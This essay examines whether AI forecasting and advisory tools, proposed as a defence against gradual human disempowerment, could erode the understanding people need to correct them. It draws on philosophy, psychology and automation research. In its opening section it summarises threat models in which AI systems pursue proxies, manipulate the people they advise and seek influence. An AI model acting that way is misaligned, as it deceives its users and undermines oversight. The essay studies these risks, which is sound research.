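# The dependence paradox of relying on AI to preserve human understanding

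## Slow loss of human control and the AI tools proposed against it

The dependence paradox is the claim that AI tools people adopt to preserve their understanding of the world may reduce that understanding, or their ability to tell whether they still have it. Some AI safety researchers warn that humanity could lose control of its future slowly, without any machine uprising. Others, and sometimes the same people, propose AI systems that forecast, summarise and advise, so that people can see such a loss coming and act in time.

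### Losing control without a takeover

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a slower catastrophe than the usual picture, in which a powerful AI system surprises its makers and seizes control. He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder because no quick signal shows success, so the helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between persuading people and helping them find out what is true.

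In the scenario that follows, society hands more of its work to systems that pursue stand-ins for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes in place of fewer crimes. Over time the stand-ins and the real aims come apart. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but the advisers around them manipulate them into thinking that their money has changed the world. Laws that seem to address real problems do so by "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems". For a while people spot these failures and patch them. Then the patching grows too complicated for human reasoning, and it too passes to trial and error. There may never be a moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a time, and informed observers disagree in good faith about whether the situation is good or bad. (The second half of the post covers AI systems that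 seek influence for its own sake and a sudden breakdown. The slow half needs no such systems.)

In the comments under the post, Christiano added that video of this world would still look fine to a human viewer, and that people would need facts "beyond human comprehension" to see the deeper problem. He also thought that the slow phase could be brief, and that people would more likely than not solve the technical problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that the halfway state would last, because he expected people with fairly trustworthy AI to use it at once to build better AI and undo the manipulation. Shulman's remedy depends on AI, so it works only if people can tell which systems are trustworthy.

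Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the slow path its name and tied it to institutions. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the work that gave people influence. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human preferences fairly well today, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
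2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' plain need for human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, because money buys political influence and policy shapes markets.
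6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

A state that depends on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reasons to keep them content, whoever wins the election. This need for human labour is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If the state instead drew its revenue from automated firms and ran on automated offices, it would have fewer reasons to keep its citizens content, even if nobody intended that.

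Loss of understanding matters in both accounts because people have to notice a drift before they can correct it. In Christiano's account, people stop patching problems when the systems outgrow human reasoning. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar difficulty in government, where human review of automated systems may come to require more AI. Their remedies include better forecasting tools and a requirement that AI outputs stay understandable to people. These two can conflict, since people may not be able to follow the reasoning of the most accurate forecaster.

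Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios of a slow loss of control include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out the resistance that history suggests would follow, as people notice what a technology is doing to them and organise against it. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly well before the most advanced systems arrive. The objection is fair against any forecast of unopposed decline, but it applies less to Christiano, who foresaw popular movements for reform and doubted only that they would be well aimed. Jedlička also stresses that people respond to their interpretation of a situation more than to the situation itself. If so, much depends on where people get their interpretations, and AI systems are becoming one of the main sources.

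### The proposed defence

If losing control slowly is dangerous partly because people don't notice it happening, one response is to help them notice. Researchers use "epistemics" for the ways people form beliefs and decide what to trust. Collective epistemics are the ways a society works out what is true and what to do, through its newspapers, courts, laboratories, statistics offices and arguments. Epistemic tools are AI systems that help with this work, mainly forecasters, summarisers and advisers.

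Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), hosted on the website of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes an early and careful case for building these tools. Finnveden expects AI eventually to automate both the production and the communication of knowledge, so that it will shape what people believe whether or not anyone plans for it. He argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because hardly anyone with power wants AI to take over but many underestimate the danger. He writes that his own probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if he thought people would hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. This is one person's judgement, unsupported by a model, but it shows how much his argument depends on people understanding their situation.

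Finnveden wants AI to be better at persuading people of true things than at persuading them of anything at all, and better at understanding the world than at building new technology. He sees a possible obstacle in the gap Christiano described. A developer can more easily measure whether a system has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true, so people might get the full use of AI only for goals that are easy to measure. Finnveden does not treat this as settled, and he points to one test in which 2024 models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things.

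Forecasting shows both the promise and the difficulty of such tools. For questions about tomorrow's news, Finnveden imagines AI systems that write questions, answer them, and score the answers against the next day's paper, producing enough data for a model to learn rules of thumb nobody could put into words. For questions one to twelve months out, there is less data, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning tend to succeed. Beyond a year, there are no known outcomes to train on, so the system has to rely on human feedback. Finnveden therefore wants the lessons from the shorter forecasts in a form people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly", rather than in a 100,000-word prompt that gives good results for reasons no one understands.

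In August 2024, Finnveden worried that the models might not yet be good enough to help much. Forethought's later work moves from the general case to particular products. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) named epistemic applications, which help people anticipate and plan for new challenges, as one of three promising groups of AI tools. In December 2025, Forethought published design sketches on collective epistemics, with ideas such as tracing a claim to its origins and tracking how reliable a speaker has been. *Design sketches: tools for strategic awareness* followed in February 2026. Strategic awareness here means an accurate view of one's situation and where it may lead. Forethought hopes it will help humanity steer away from gradual disempowerment and similar failures, "which without awareness are very difficult to notice and stop".

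*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that AI agents could act as an "epistemic backstop" that flags fallacies and factual errors in political debate as they occur.

### What a user would put in and get back

The February sketches describe three tools, none of them a finished product.

"Ambient superforecasting" would make good forecasts as easy to get as web search results. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional records at predicting events.) In Forethought's illustration, a user asks how good UK AI will be in two years. That question is too vague to check against events, so the system first turns it into several more precise versions, such as whether a British company will have a model in the top ten of a named ranking by a given date. The user may help choose between versions. For each one, a model tuned for forecasting makes a starting estimate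 from groups of similar past cases, searches for other relevant information, possibly in the user's private files, and produces probabilities or ranges. The user then gets a summary with charts and an explanation of how the questions answered may differ from what the user had in mind. The tool might also warn that its record in this area is weak, or explain which disagreements cause forecasts to differ.

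Forethought judged in February 2026 that AI forecasters were already comparable to strong human ones, but that their calibration was inconsistent. (A calibrated forecaster's 70 per cent predictions come true about 70 per cent of the time.) The AI forecasters also often failed to recognise when a question was unlike anything they had learned from. Forethought calls this a key problem because past cases help least on some of the most important questions. Forethought adds that it becomes "almost mandatory to consult them" if the systems become good enough to beat any unaided human.

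"Scenario planning on tap" explores what might happen in a situation and what would change the outcome. The user describes the situation, such as the secession of California in Forethought's drawing, and a proposed action. The system asks for details, and the user can fix each one or leave it open. It then identifies the main actors and forces and simulates events step by step. Language models play the actors, much as people do in a war game, while a "game master" model decides what each move leads to. After hundreds of runs, the system reports how often each outcome occurred, which moments the result depended on, and where a small change could have changed it. The user can then ask what would happen under a different plan.

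These results are much harder to check than forecasts. Nobody can test a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and any bias in the game master affects everything that follows from its rulings. Developers can try the system on historical cases or compare its output with expert judgement, but Forethought concedes that neither method can fully establish whether the output reflects real forces or is only a set of coherent stories.

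The last tool is automated OSINT (open-source intelligence), which analyses information that anyone can obtain, such as financial disclosures, company structures and past statements. A user reading a news story clicks on something that a company or politician has said or done. The system compares it with a database of facts and earlier inferences about the people and organisations involved, then returns about a page on their likely incentives, what they may be keeping to themselves, and what a reader can infer. One variant would assess conflicting accounts. If a company blames a foreign state for a hack and its competitors blame an insider, the tool might give the first account a probability of 23 per cent and the second 77, show the evidence for each, and let readers enter their own starting assumptions. Forethought admits that plausible theories are easy to generate, and that public information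 is sometimes not enough to show which is right.

Early users are more likely to be governments, companies and other organisations than private individuals, because the tools may take time to learn and need a lot of computing power to run. Most people would see the results indirectly, in search pages and news articles. Forethought hopes people will base their trust on published track records, and warns that those who trust the outputs too much will make badly calibrated decisions. It also expects some users to use the tools for scheming or manipulation. Its best guess is that the overall effect would be positive, though it describes this as a judgement call worth revisiting.

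### Delegation and dependence

All three tools let people delegate some of their thinking to an AI system. The user who asks about British AI delegates deciding what the question means, choosing the comparable cases, weighing the evidence and writing the summary. Often the user loses nothing by this. Someone who would otherwise have relied on a hunch or a pundit's column gives up no careful reasoning by consulting a forecaster.

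Finnveden nevertheless saw a long-term drawback. AI makes delegation cheap because software is free to copy. This could bring good analysis to people who could never have paid for it, but it could also weaken people's incentives to reason well once their own reasoning no longer affects how much power they have.

Epistemic dependence means relying on someone or something else for beliefs one cannot check alone. It is normal for patients to depend on doctors this way, and for scientists to depend on colleagues in other fields. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) distinguishes ordinary reliance on experts from reliance on an AI system whose output no human understands. A human expert understands the answer on the community's behalf, and others can question the expert, dispute the answer and hold the expert responsible for it. Nobody fills that role when no human understands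 the output.

Tools for noticing a loss of human control could deepen the delegation that helps to cause it, and people who rely on AI to understand the world could lose the means to check what it tells them. Forethought itself, in *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026), lists epistemic dependence among the ways AI could make thinking worse. *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), also from Forethought, ranks this problem below tools that mislead people undetected and misplaced trust that is hard to dislodge, but adds that a decline in critical reasoning would make other risks worse.

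## What it takes to understand something rather than be told it

Whether AI tools protect or erode human understanding depends on what counts as understanding. Here, understanding something means grasping how and why it is so. People show this by explaining it, predicting what would happen if conditions changed, and challenging claims about it. A person can know that something is true without understanding it.

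*Testifying Understanding* (Kenneth Boyd, 2017) sets out the problem with an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because of faulty wiring, and a father tells his young son so. The boy now has a true belief about the cause. He may also know it, because his father is a trustworthy source who knows what happened. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down.

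The boy knows because someone told him, which philosophers call knowledge by testimony. Much everyday knowledge is like this, and there is nothing wrong with it. A tourist who asks a passer-by for directions to a Chicago skyscraper learns the way, although the passer-by did most of the thinking.

Alison Hills, another philosopher, gives an unusually exact account of what the boy lacks. As Boyd reports it, someone who understands why a thing happened can do all of the following:

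1. follow another person's explanation of it;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. work out from the cause that the event would follow, or probably would;
4. do the same for a similar case with a different cause and outcome;
5. supply the right cause when they hear of the event;
6. supply the right cause when they hear of a similar event.

A boy who has memorised the words "faulty wiring" can repeat them when someone asks about the fire. But he won't see the danger in a lamp with a frayed cord, and if a neighbour's toaster catches fire, he won't know where to look for the cause. Similar cases like these best distinguish understanding from a good memory. Stephen Grimm makes the related point that people who grasp a system with many parts can anticipate how a change in one part would, or would not, change the others.

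Feeling that one understands something is a poor guide to whether one does. Federica Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, imagines a beginner in astronomy who cannot see why some planets seem to reverse direction in the sky. Someone tells her that these planets circle the Earth while also moving around smaller circles. The reversal stops puzzling her, and she comes to expect it. But the explanation is false, so she only feels that she understands.

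An explanation can be good without being entirely true. Physicists learn how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas depend on one another from a model whose molecules have no size and do not attract each other. No such gas exists, yet the model helps people understand real ones. Malfatti therefore proposes that, instead of simply demanding truth, people check whether their beliefs keep working when they act on them and whether those beliefs survive comparison with what others think, especially experts. The comparison is less useful if everyone got their opinion from the same AI system.

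### Whether telling can pass understanding on

An AI summary tells people things, so it matters whether people can come to understand something by being told it. Many philosophers think they cannot. Linda Zagzebski holds that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding, in the hope that the student will reach it. Hills likewise denies that testimony can give people understanding in the way it gives them knowledge. On this view, people have to grasp things for themselves. Malfatti compares this to learning backstroke, where a learner who listens carefully and trusts the instructor completely still has to get into the pool.

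Boyd thinks this holds for hard subjects but not for easy ones. He divides understanding into information, which a speaker can supply, and a grasp of how the pieces of information connect. Some connections are so simple that anyone who follows the sentence grasps them. Someone who has seen a video game before can understand *Pong* just by being told that you move the paddle to hit the square.

How easy something is to understand also depends on the listener. An experienced boxer may understand how to fight a left-hander as soon as she hears that it is like fighting a right-hander, except that you counter the left. A beginner would have to think the advice through, and probably spar for a while.

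The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because Boyd accepts that a speaker presumably cannot always pass on difficult understanding. His argument still matters for AI advice, because a summary of an economic forecast may give an economist new understanding but give other readers only a conclusion to repeat. The economist acquired the necessary background through years of doing such work. If AI tools take over that work, fewer people may have the background to understand the summaries easily.

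Boyd assumes, for the sake of argument, that a speaker must understand something to pass that understanding on. If so, it would matter whether AI systems understand anything. But he also mentions Jennifer Lackey's view that listeners learn from a speaker's words, whatever the speaker's state of mind, and sees no reason why that view should not apply to understanding too. If it does, a reader could gain understanding from a good AI explanation even if the system that wrote it understood nothing.

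Malfatti is more interested in why some explanations work and others don't than in whether understanding can pass directly from speaker to listener. In her account, people understand a fact when it fits with the rest of what they believe. It can fail to fit because nothing they believed led them to expect it, because it contradicts something they believed, or because it has no connection to anything else and they can do nothing with it. She borrows a case in which an angel tells Isaac Newton that gravity is an effect of curved space-time. Newton trusts the angel entirely, but he understands gravity no better, because the claim conflicts with the rest of his physics and he lacks the concepts and mathematics to use it.

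Good teachers, then, know what their listeners already believe and adjust what they tell them. An AI adviser that asks users what they think before it explains could be good at this, and better than a textbook. The same skill could also make a false explanation fit a user's existing mistakes, as the story about planets on small circles fitted the beginner's. (The dispute is still going on. Walters (2025), in *Transmitting Understanding*, divides the process into three stages, traces the conflicting intuitions to them, and concludes that people can transmit understanding.)

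### What a community has to keep

Hills and Boyd mostly ask whether one person understands one thing, but the worry about AI also concerns whole professions and societies. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, published in October 2026, the computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni define understanding for a community of scientists. They give it three dimensions:

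- Comprehension is people's ability to explain claims, along with the assumptions, methods and limitations behind them.
- Critical assessment is people's ability to challenge and evaluate those claims, and to reject them when necessary.
- Capability retention is the community's continued ability to use the necessary skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

Heidari and Mohseni think people will often still be able to comprehend what AI produces. They expect heavy reliance on AI to do more damage to critical assessment and to people's ability to retain their capabilities.

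They also require understanding to be collective and durable. A community can collectively understand something no single member fully grasps, as long as its members together hold the pieces and can check and contest the whole. If no member grasped any of it, the group's understanding would be empty. Malfatti's *The Social Fabric of Understanding* (2025) similarly treats understanding as a social achievement, since people usually come to see things clearly with help from others.

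"Durable" means that each generation passes the ability to understand on to the next. An archive of correct results is not enough, because research also depends on skills that nobody can fully write down. A field could publish more every year and still lose its understanding if its experienced members retired without training successors.

One objection is that science loses understanding all the time and carries on. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when scientists gave up a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, whom anyone could question. Earlier tools also left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the judging as well. This is a good reply where AI takes over both the work and the checking, but where people still check the results themselves, AI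 is closer to the statistical software.

Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is a claim whose correctness people have checked by methods their community accepts, such as repeating an experiment or running a proof through a proof-checking program. Verification does not guarantee truth. Repeating an experiment shows that a result is robust. A proof checker shows only that a formal statement follows, and the checker may be faulty or the statement may not capture what the mathematicians meant. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. Many of the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 were at first verified but not understood.

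### Five cases

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly and never explains. If people ask it for a vaccine, they get one that works, but they cannot say why it works, so comprehension is missing. They can test the vaccine but cannot challenge the reasoning behind it, so critical assessment is mostly missing too. Capability retention would disappear more slowly. The world's biologists would still know how to develop vaccines when the oracle arrived, and would lose that ability only if they stopped practising and training others. A world that relied on the oracle for long enough could not carry on without it.

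Chess engines are a real and much narrower example. Emmanuel Jeannot (2026) points out in *The Industrialization of Research* that even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain an engine's move, and that people trust the move because the engine wins. Grandmasters can still play excellent chess without the engine, so they have kept their own ability even though they don't understand some of its best moves.

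The four-colour theorem is harder to classify. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken presented a proof that used a computer to check more cases than any person could survey. Mathematicians then debated whether they had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true. Heidari and Mohseni explain that mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its overall strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program that checked the cases.

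Part of comprehension is missing here, since nobody can take in the whole argument and see why every case works. Mathematicians can still assess the proof critically by examining the strategy and looking for mistakes in the program. They need a computer to repeat the check, but any suitable computer will do, and they know how to write the program themselves. The theorem was therefore a verified and partly understood finding from early on. A proof whose strategy nobody understood would be much further from an understood finding.

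Doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work. They used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a full account of the mechanism, and they still use lithium that way. They can nevertheless assess much about these drugs critically, because they can run trials, compare doses, record side effects and stop using a drug that does harm. They also don't need an AI system to continue. People who don't know why a drug works are less able to predict when it will fail, but these drugs show that it can be sensible to act on a verified finding long before anyone understands it.

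The last case is a minister who has read an AI briefing on next winter's electricity supply. It warns of shortages because gas stores are low and two power stations are closed for repairs. The minister repeats this fluently in an interview, but has no idea what to say when a journalist asks what would happen if one of the power stations reopened in November. Critical assessment is missing, because the minister cannot challenge the conclusion without knowing which facts it depends on. Comprehension is also weaker than it sounded, since the minister cannot use the explanation to answer a new question.

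Capability retention may be missing too, depending on what the minister's officials can do. If they could produce a similar analysis and answer the journalist's question, the government still understands its electricity supply, and the minister is relying on colleagues in the ordinary way. If the officials have also only read the briefing, nobody in the ministry understands the electricity supply.

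### Why people think they understand

The minister may have felt well prepared. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, rating their understanding again along the way.

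People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something than before. They overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have since found this illusion of understanding in experts, and *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) studied it in young schoolchildren. Forecasts and policy advice are largely about cause and effect, where people overrate their understanding most.

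One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker. They want instructions, not an account of radio waves, but English uses the same words for both. Success can also mislead people. Malfatti notes that people often get good results with something because it is easy to use, even when their beliefs about it are wrong. The same could happen to someone who makes good decisions with a good AI adviser.

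In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), anthropologist Lisa Messeri and psychologist M. J. Crockett apply these findings to scientists who use AI. They start from the fact that people share knowledge and easily mistake what others know for what they know themselves. In one study, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated their own knowledge.

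Messeri and Crockett argue that a scientist whose AI model predicts something with 97 per cent accuracy may likewise think they understand it. But a model can predict well even if it works very differently from the process that produced the data. They don't expect better models to solve the problem, since people may place more trust in more convincing systems. Much of their evidence comes from members of the public and students, so their claim about scientists is more a plausible warning than a measured finding. Daniel Heck is more hopeful in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026). He argues that all explanations are incomplete, and that scientists can expose their illusions by stating their predictions in advance and turning their theories into formal models.

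Later work has looked at explanations of AI systems themselves. In an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, reported in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who read explanations of how an AI model made its decisions felt that they understood it, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared charts explaining an AI system's decisions with the same charts accompanied by text from a language model. People who had the text reported understanding the decisions better and trusting the AI more, and part of the increase in trust was linked to the increase in reported understanding. These ratings don't measure whether anyone understood more, and Chromik's result suggests that researchers should test that before treating higher ratings as an improvement.

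### Four ways to test it

People judge their own understanding badly, so it is better to ask them to use it. The simplest test is to have them explain the matter in their own words without looking at the AI's answer. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments suggest that trying to explain something also makes people more realistic about what they know. But someone with a good memory can seem to understand when they don't, as the minister did until the journalist's question.

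A tester can therefore change one fact and ask what follows. The tester might ask the minister how the forecast would change if the winter were mild, or if a neighbouring country stopped exporting electricity. The change must be one the briefing did not discuss. Some changes should make no difference, because people who understand a forecast also know which facts it does not depend on.

Critical assessment needs a different test, in which someone plants an error in a summary or an argument and sees whether readers find it. The error should be in the reasoning, such as a conclusion that does not follow from the figures, since a careful proofreader could catch a misspelt name without understanding the text. Readers should also get some versions with no planted error, because otherwise a person who distrusts everything would get full marks.

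The last test is to have people do the task without the tool. Heidari and Mohseni recommend something close to this for doctoral students, who would defend their methods aloud, analyse data live in examinations and criticise unfamiliar work. They prefer such tests to rules about AI use because nobody can see what a student does in private. A government department might run a similar test by switching off its AI system for a week and having officials produce a usable electricity forecast. The minister and most officials would not have to take part, as long as enough officials could do the work and teach it to new staff.

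## The argument that the tools defeat their own purpose

Suppose a ministry did switch off its AI system for a week, and its officials could not produce a forecast without it. They would have lost a skill, but the system might still have served its purpose, because the ministry may have planned better for every winter since it arrived. Showing that such a tool defeats its own purpose takes a longer argument, with four premises:

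1. The world is becoming too fast and complex for people to follow without epistemic tools.
2. When people take a conclusion from a tool, they skip the work through which they would have come to understand the matter.
3. People can correct the tool only with understanding that they hold apart from it.
4. The loss of understanding is hard to notice, because the tool also supplies the picture of the world in which the loss would show.

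If all four are true, tools that people adopt to preserve their understanding weaken their means of telling whether they still have it.

Officials at the ministry might adopt the system because nobody can keep track of gas stores, weather and foreign power stations at once. Each year they would read its forecast instead of making their own, so new officials would never learn how. The system might then make a mistake that only someone who understood how these factors interact would catch, and the ministry would no longer employ such a person. Nobody would have noticed the loss of expertise, because the briefings would be as clear as ever, and officials would judge their grasp of electricity by how easily they followed them.

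The conclusion comes in three strengths:

- **A cost.** People give up some understanding or skill in return for the tool's help. They may still be better off overall.
- **A steady erosion.** The loss keeps growing as people go on using the tool and as new people replace those who learned without it, and nothing in the ordinary course of work stops it.
- **Outright self-defeat.** People end up less able to tell what is going on, or whether they still understand it, than they would have been without the tool.

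Some learning is lost whenever people use the tools to skip work they would have learned from, as has happened with pocket calculators for decades. The tools erode understanding only if these losses add up. Showing that the tools defeat their own purpose requires all four premises and a comparison with what people would have done without them.

### A precedent from factories and cockpits

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge worked out much of this argument for industrial plants and aircraft. She considered plants in which automatic controls ran the process while a human operator watched, ready to take over if something went wrong. Designers who thought operators unreliable automated as much as they could, which left the operator with the tasks the designers did not know how to automate.

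Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. But physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automatic controls may be a beginner again. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons do little good without practice. Yet operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. The people monitoring the automated plants of the time had mostly learned to run them by hand, but nobody could expect the next generation to have those skills.

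Automatic controls are also hard to check. Companies install computers because computers can weigh more factors than people can, and do it faster. The operator therefore cannot check each decision, and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how it could be good enough to identify the bad ones. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". The controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is too big to control. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

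She did not think advice from a computer would avoid the problem. Operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who have worked out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. She also wondered whether operators might learn less about the plant if a display let them take in information without thinking about it. People who read a clear AI summary might likewise learn less about its subject.

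Two differences affect how far the comparison holds. Many of the difficulties Bainbridge describes come from time pressure, and she ended by observing that people without it can be impressive problem solvers. A minister with a week to consider a briefing is in a better position than an operator with thirty seconds. But a fault in a plant sooner or later ruins a batch or sets off an alarm, while a mistake in a briefing about the 2040s may go unnoticed for many years. Bainbridge's short paper draws on other people's studies and her own observations of industry, so it is better evidence of how such a decline could happen than of how large it would be with AI advice.

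### Slowing down instead of keeping up

If people could follow events without epistemic tools, they could avoid dependence by not using them. Forethought expects following events unaided to become harder, because AI will make the world more complex even as it helps people process information. Technology might advance so quickly that people could not keep up even with the best tools.

But if the pace is the problem, society could try to slow it down, and institutions can already do some of this. Heidari and Mohseni think that keeping human peer review will require limits on how many papers each author may submit, and they object to developers who release scientific results faster than anyone can examine them. A parliament could likewise refuse to vote on a bill its members have had no time to read.

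Slowing down has drawbacks, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that people may die waiting for a cure that AI could have found years sooner. It is also hard to do alone, because a government that takes a month over a decision still has to deal with companies and other governments that take an hour. People also have to agree that they should slow down, and they probably won't unless they can see where things are heading. If Finnveden is right that many powerful people underestimate the danger of AI, good forecasts might persuade them to slow down.

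So the first premise is probably true of some subjects, such as financial markets or AI research itself, and false of others. Where it is false, people can do some of the thinking themselves without losing much.

### Whether help frees people to think harder

Bainbridge reports evidence for and against the idea that people who use a tool for one part of a job may put more thought into the rest. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots on autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. But they reported planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they did not have to fly and think at the same time. Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand when controlling one simple process, but better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit simulator. Help seems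 most useful to people who are already overloaded.

What people lose also depends on which part of the work they hand over. Heidari and Mohseni point out that someone reviewing a well-ordered body of research comes to understand it mainly by putting the findings together, so they lose little if AI finds and sorts the papers. An ethnographer, however, learns through a relationship with the people they study, and having AI conduct the interviews takes away that way of learning as well as the labour.

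By this standard, Forethought's proposed forecaster takes over a lot, including the steps that would teach a human forecaster the most. The proposed scenario tool leaves more to the user, and a user who guessed the result before each run would be practising one of the main skills that make up understanding.

People also do not always put the effort they save into deeper thought. Officials who save three hours on a forecast may spend them using the tool to produce another one. Tasks that look like drudgery can also help people stay familiar with their work. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who steps in only for the difficult decisions does not have that feel for the process.

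The second premise is therefore too strong. People who take a conclusion from a tool lose the chance to learn from the work unless they do some of it themselves, before or after they see the answer. Experiments can test how often people do this work. In one that Heidari and Mohseni cite, AI help with an unfamiliar programming library left people worse at finding bugs.

### Depending on experts is normal

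If people could rely only on sources they were able to correct, they would have to give up most of their beliefs. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists some of his own, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He had no evidence for any of them. He could imagine what it would take to get the evidence for one of them, but life is too short to get it for them all.

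Hardwig, a philosopher, argues that a layperson who relies on an expert has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for a belief. The layperson has not done the research and may be unable to do it, or to judge or even understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig thinks it is still rational to believe the expert. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. Laypeople can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is any good.

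*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, a reply to Hardwig, disputes the claim that laypeople have no evidence in these cases, arguing that their good reasons for trusting the expert are evidence. But Hardwig had already noted that most of his argument holds whether or not those reasons count as evidence, as long as the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.

Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and five groups then divided up the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. Hardwig suggests that they may know the result only as a group.

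The dependence paradox faces a serious challenge. If physicists can rely on work they cannot check, it is not obvious why a minister should not rely on a forecaster with a better record than any official.

Hardwig's own account provides part of the answer, since he argues that a chain of people relying on one another is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. The chain in the physics collaboration does, because each number was worked out by one of the physicists. When nobody understands an AI output, the chain has no such person at its end, which is why Heidari and Mohseni do not accept that relying on AI is just more of the same kind of reliance. They add that current AI systems have no reputation to lose and that nobody can discipline them as a profession disciplines its members, although people can hold the developers to account.

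AI also weakens one of the few checks that Hardwig leaves to laypeople. They cannot judge an expert's evidence, but they can sometimes see that an expert has money at stake, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. People can ask what an AI system's developer stands to gain, but they have much less experience of working out what the system itself is aiming at.

Heidari and Mohseni's reply succeeds only where nobody understands the output. An energy economist can follow most of the reasoning in an AI forecast of gas prices and say where it is weak. If a ministry employs such economists and they read the reasoning, the ministry depends on AI much as it has always depended on experts. The problem begins when the economists also rely on the forecast instead of checking its reasoning.

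### Whether the tool's answer should replace one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski doubts that telling people things can give them understanding, but she thinks they should often let an authority settle what they believe. Her central claim in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), quoted in Anne Baril's review of the book, is that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and does not simply join them. Philosophers call this preemption. Zagzebski adapts it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority and extends it to instruments such as thermometers and GPS. It applies when people conscientiously judge that they will do better by believing the authority than by trying to work the matter out themselves.

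Deferring to a good adviser is attractive because disagreeing with it is a poor reason to overrule it. In a hypothetical case, an adviser is right on 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions, a user is right on 60 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 questions, the adviser would be right and the user wrong about 34 times, and the reverse would happen about 9 times. A user who overruled the adviser at every disagreement would therefore be wrong in about 34 of 43 cases.

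In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it leads to problems. One worry is that people who stop using their own reasons have nothing to fall back on if the authority is unreliable, and another is that they would have to accept outrageous claims. *Preemptive Authority*, a defence of preemption, answers that laypeople can reject some outrageous expert judgements, but not merely because they are outrageous, since some outrageous judgements are true. This matters for AI forecasts, because an accurate warning about an unprecedented change might well sound absurd.

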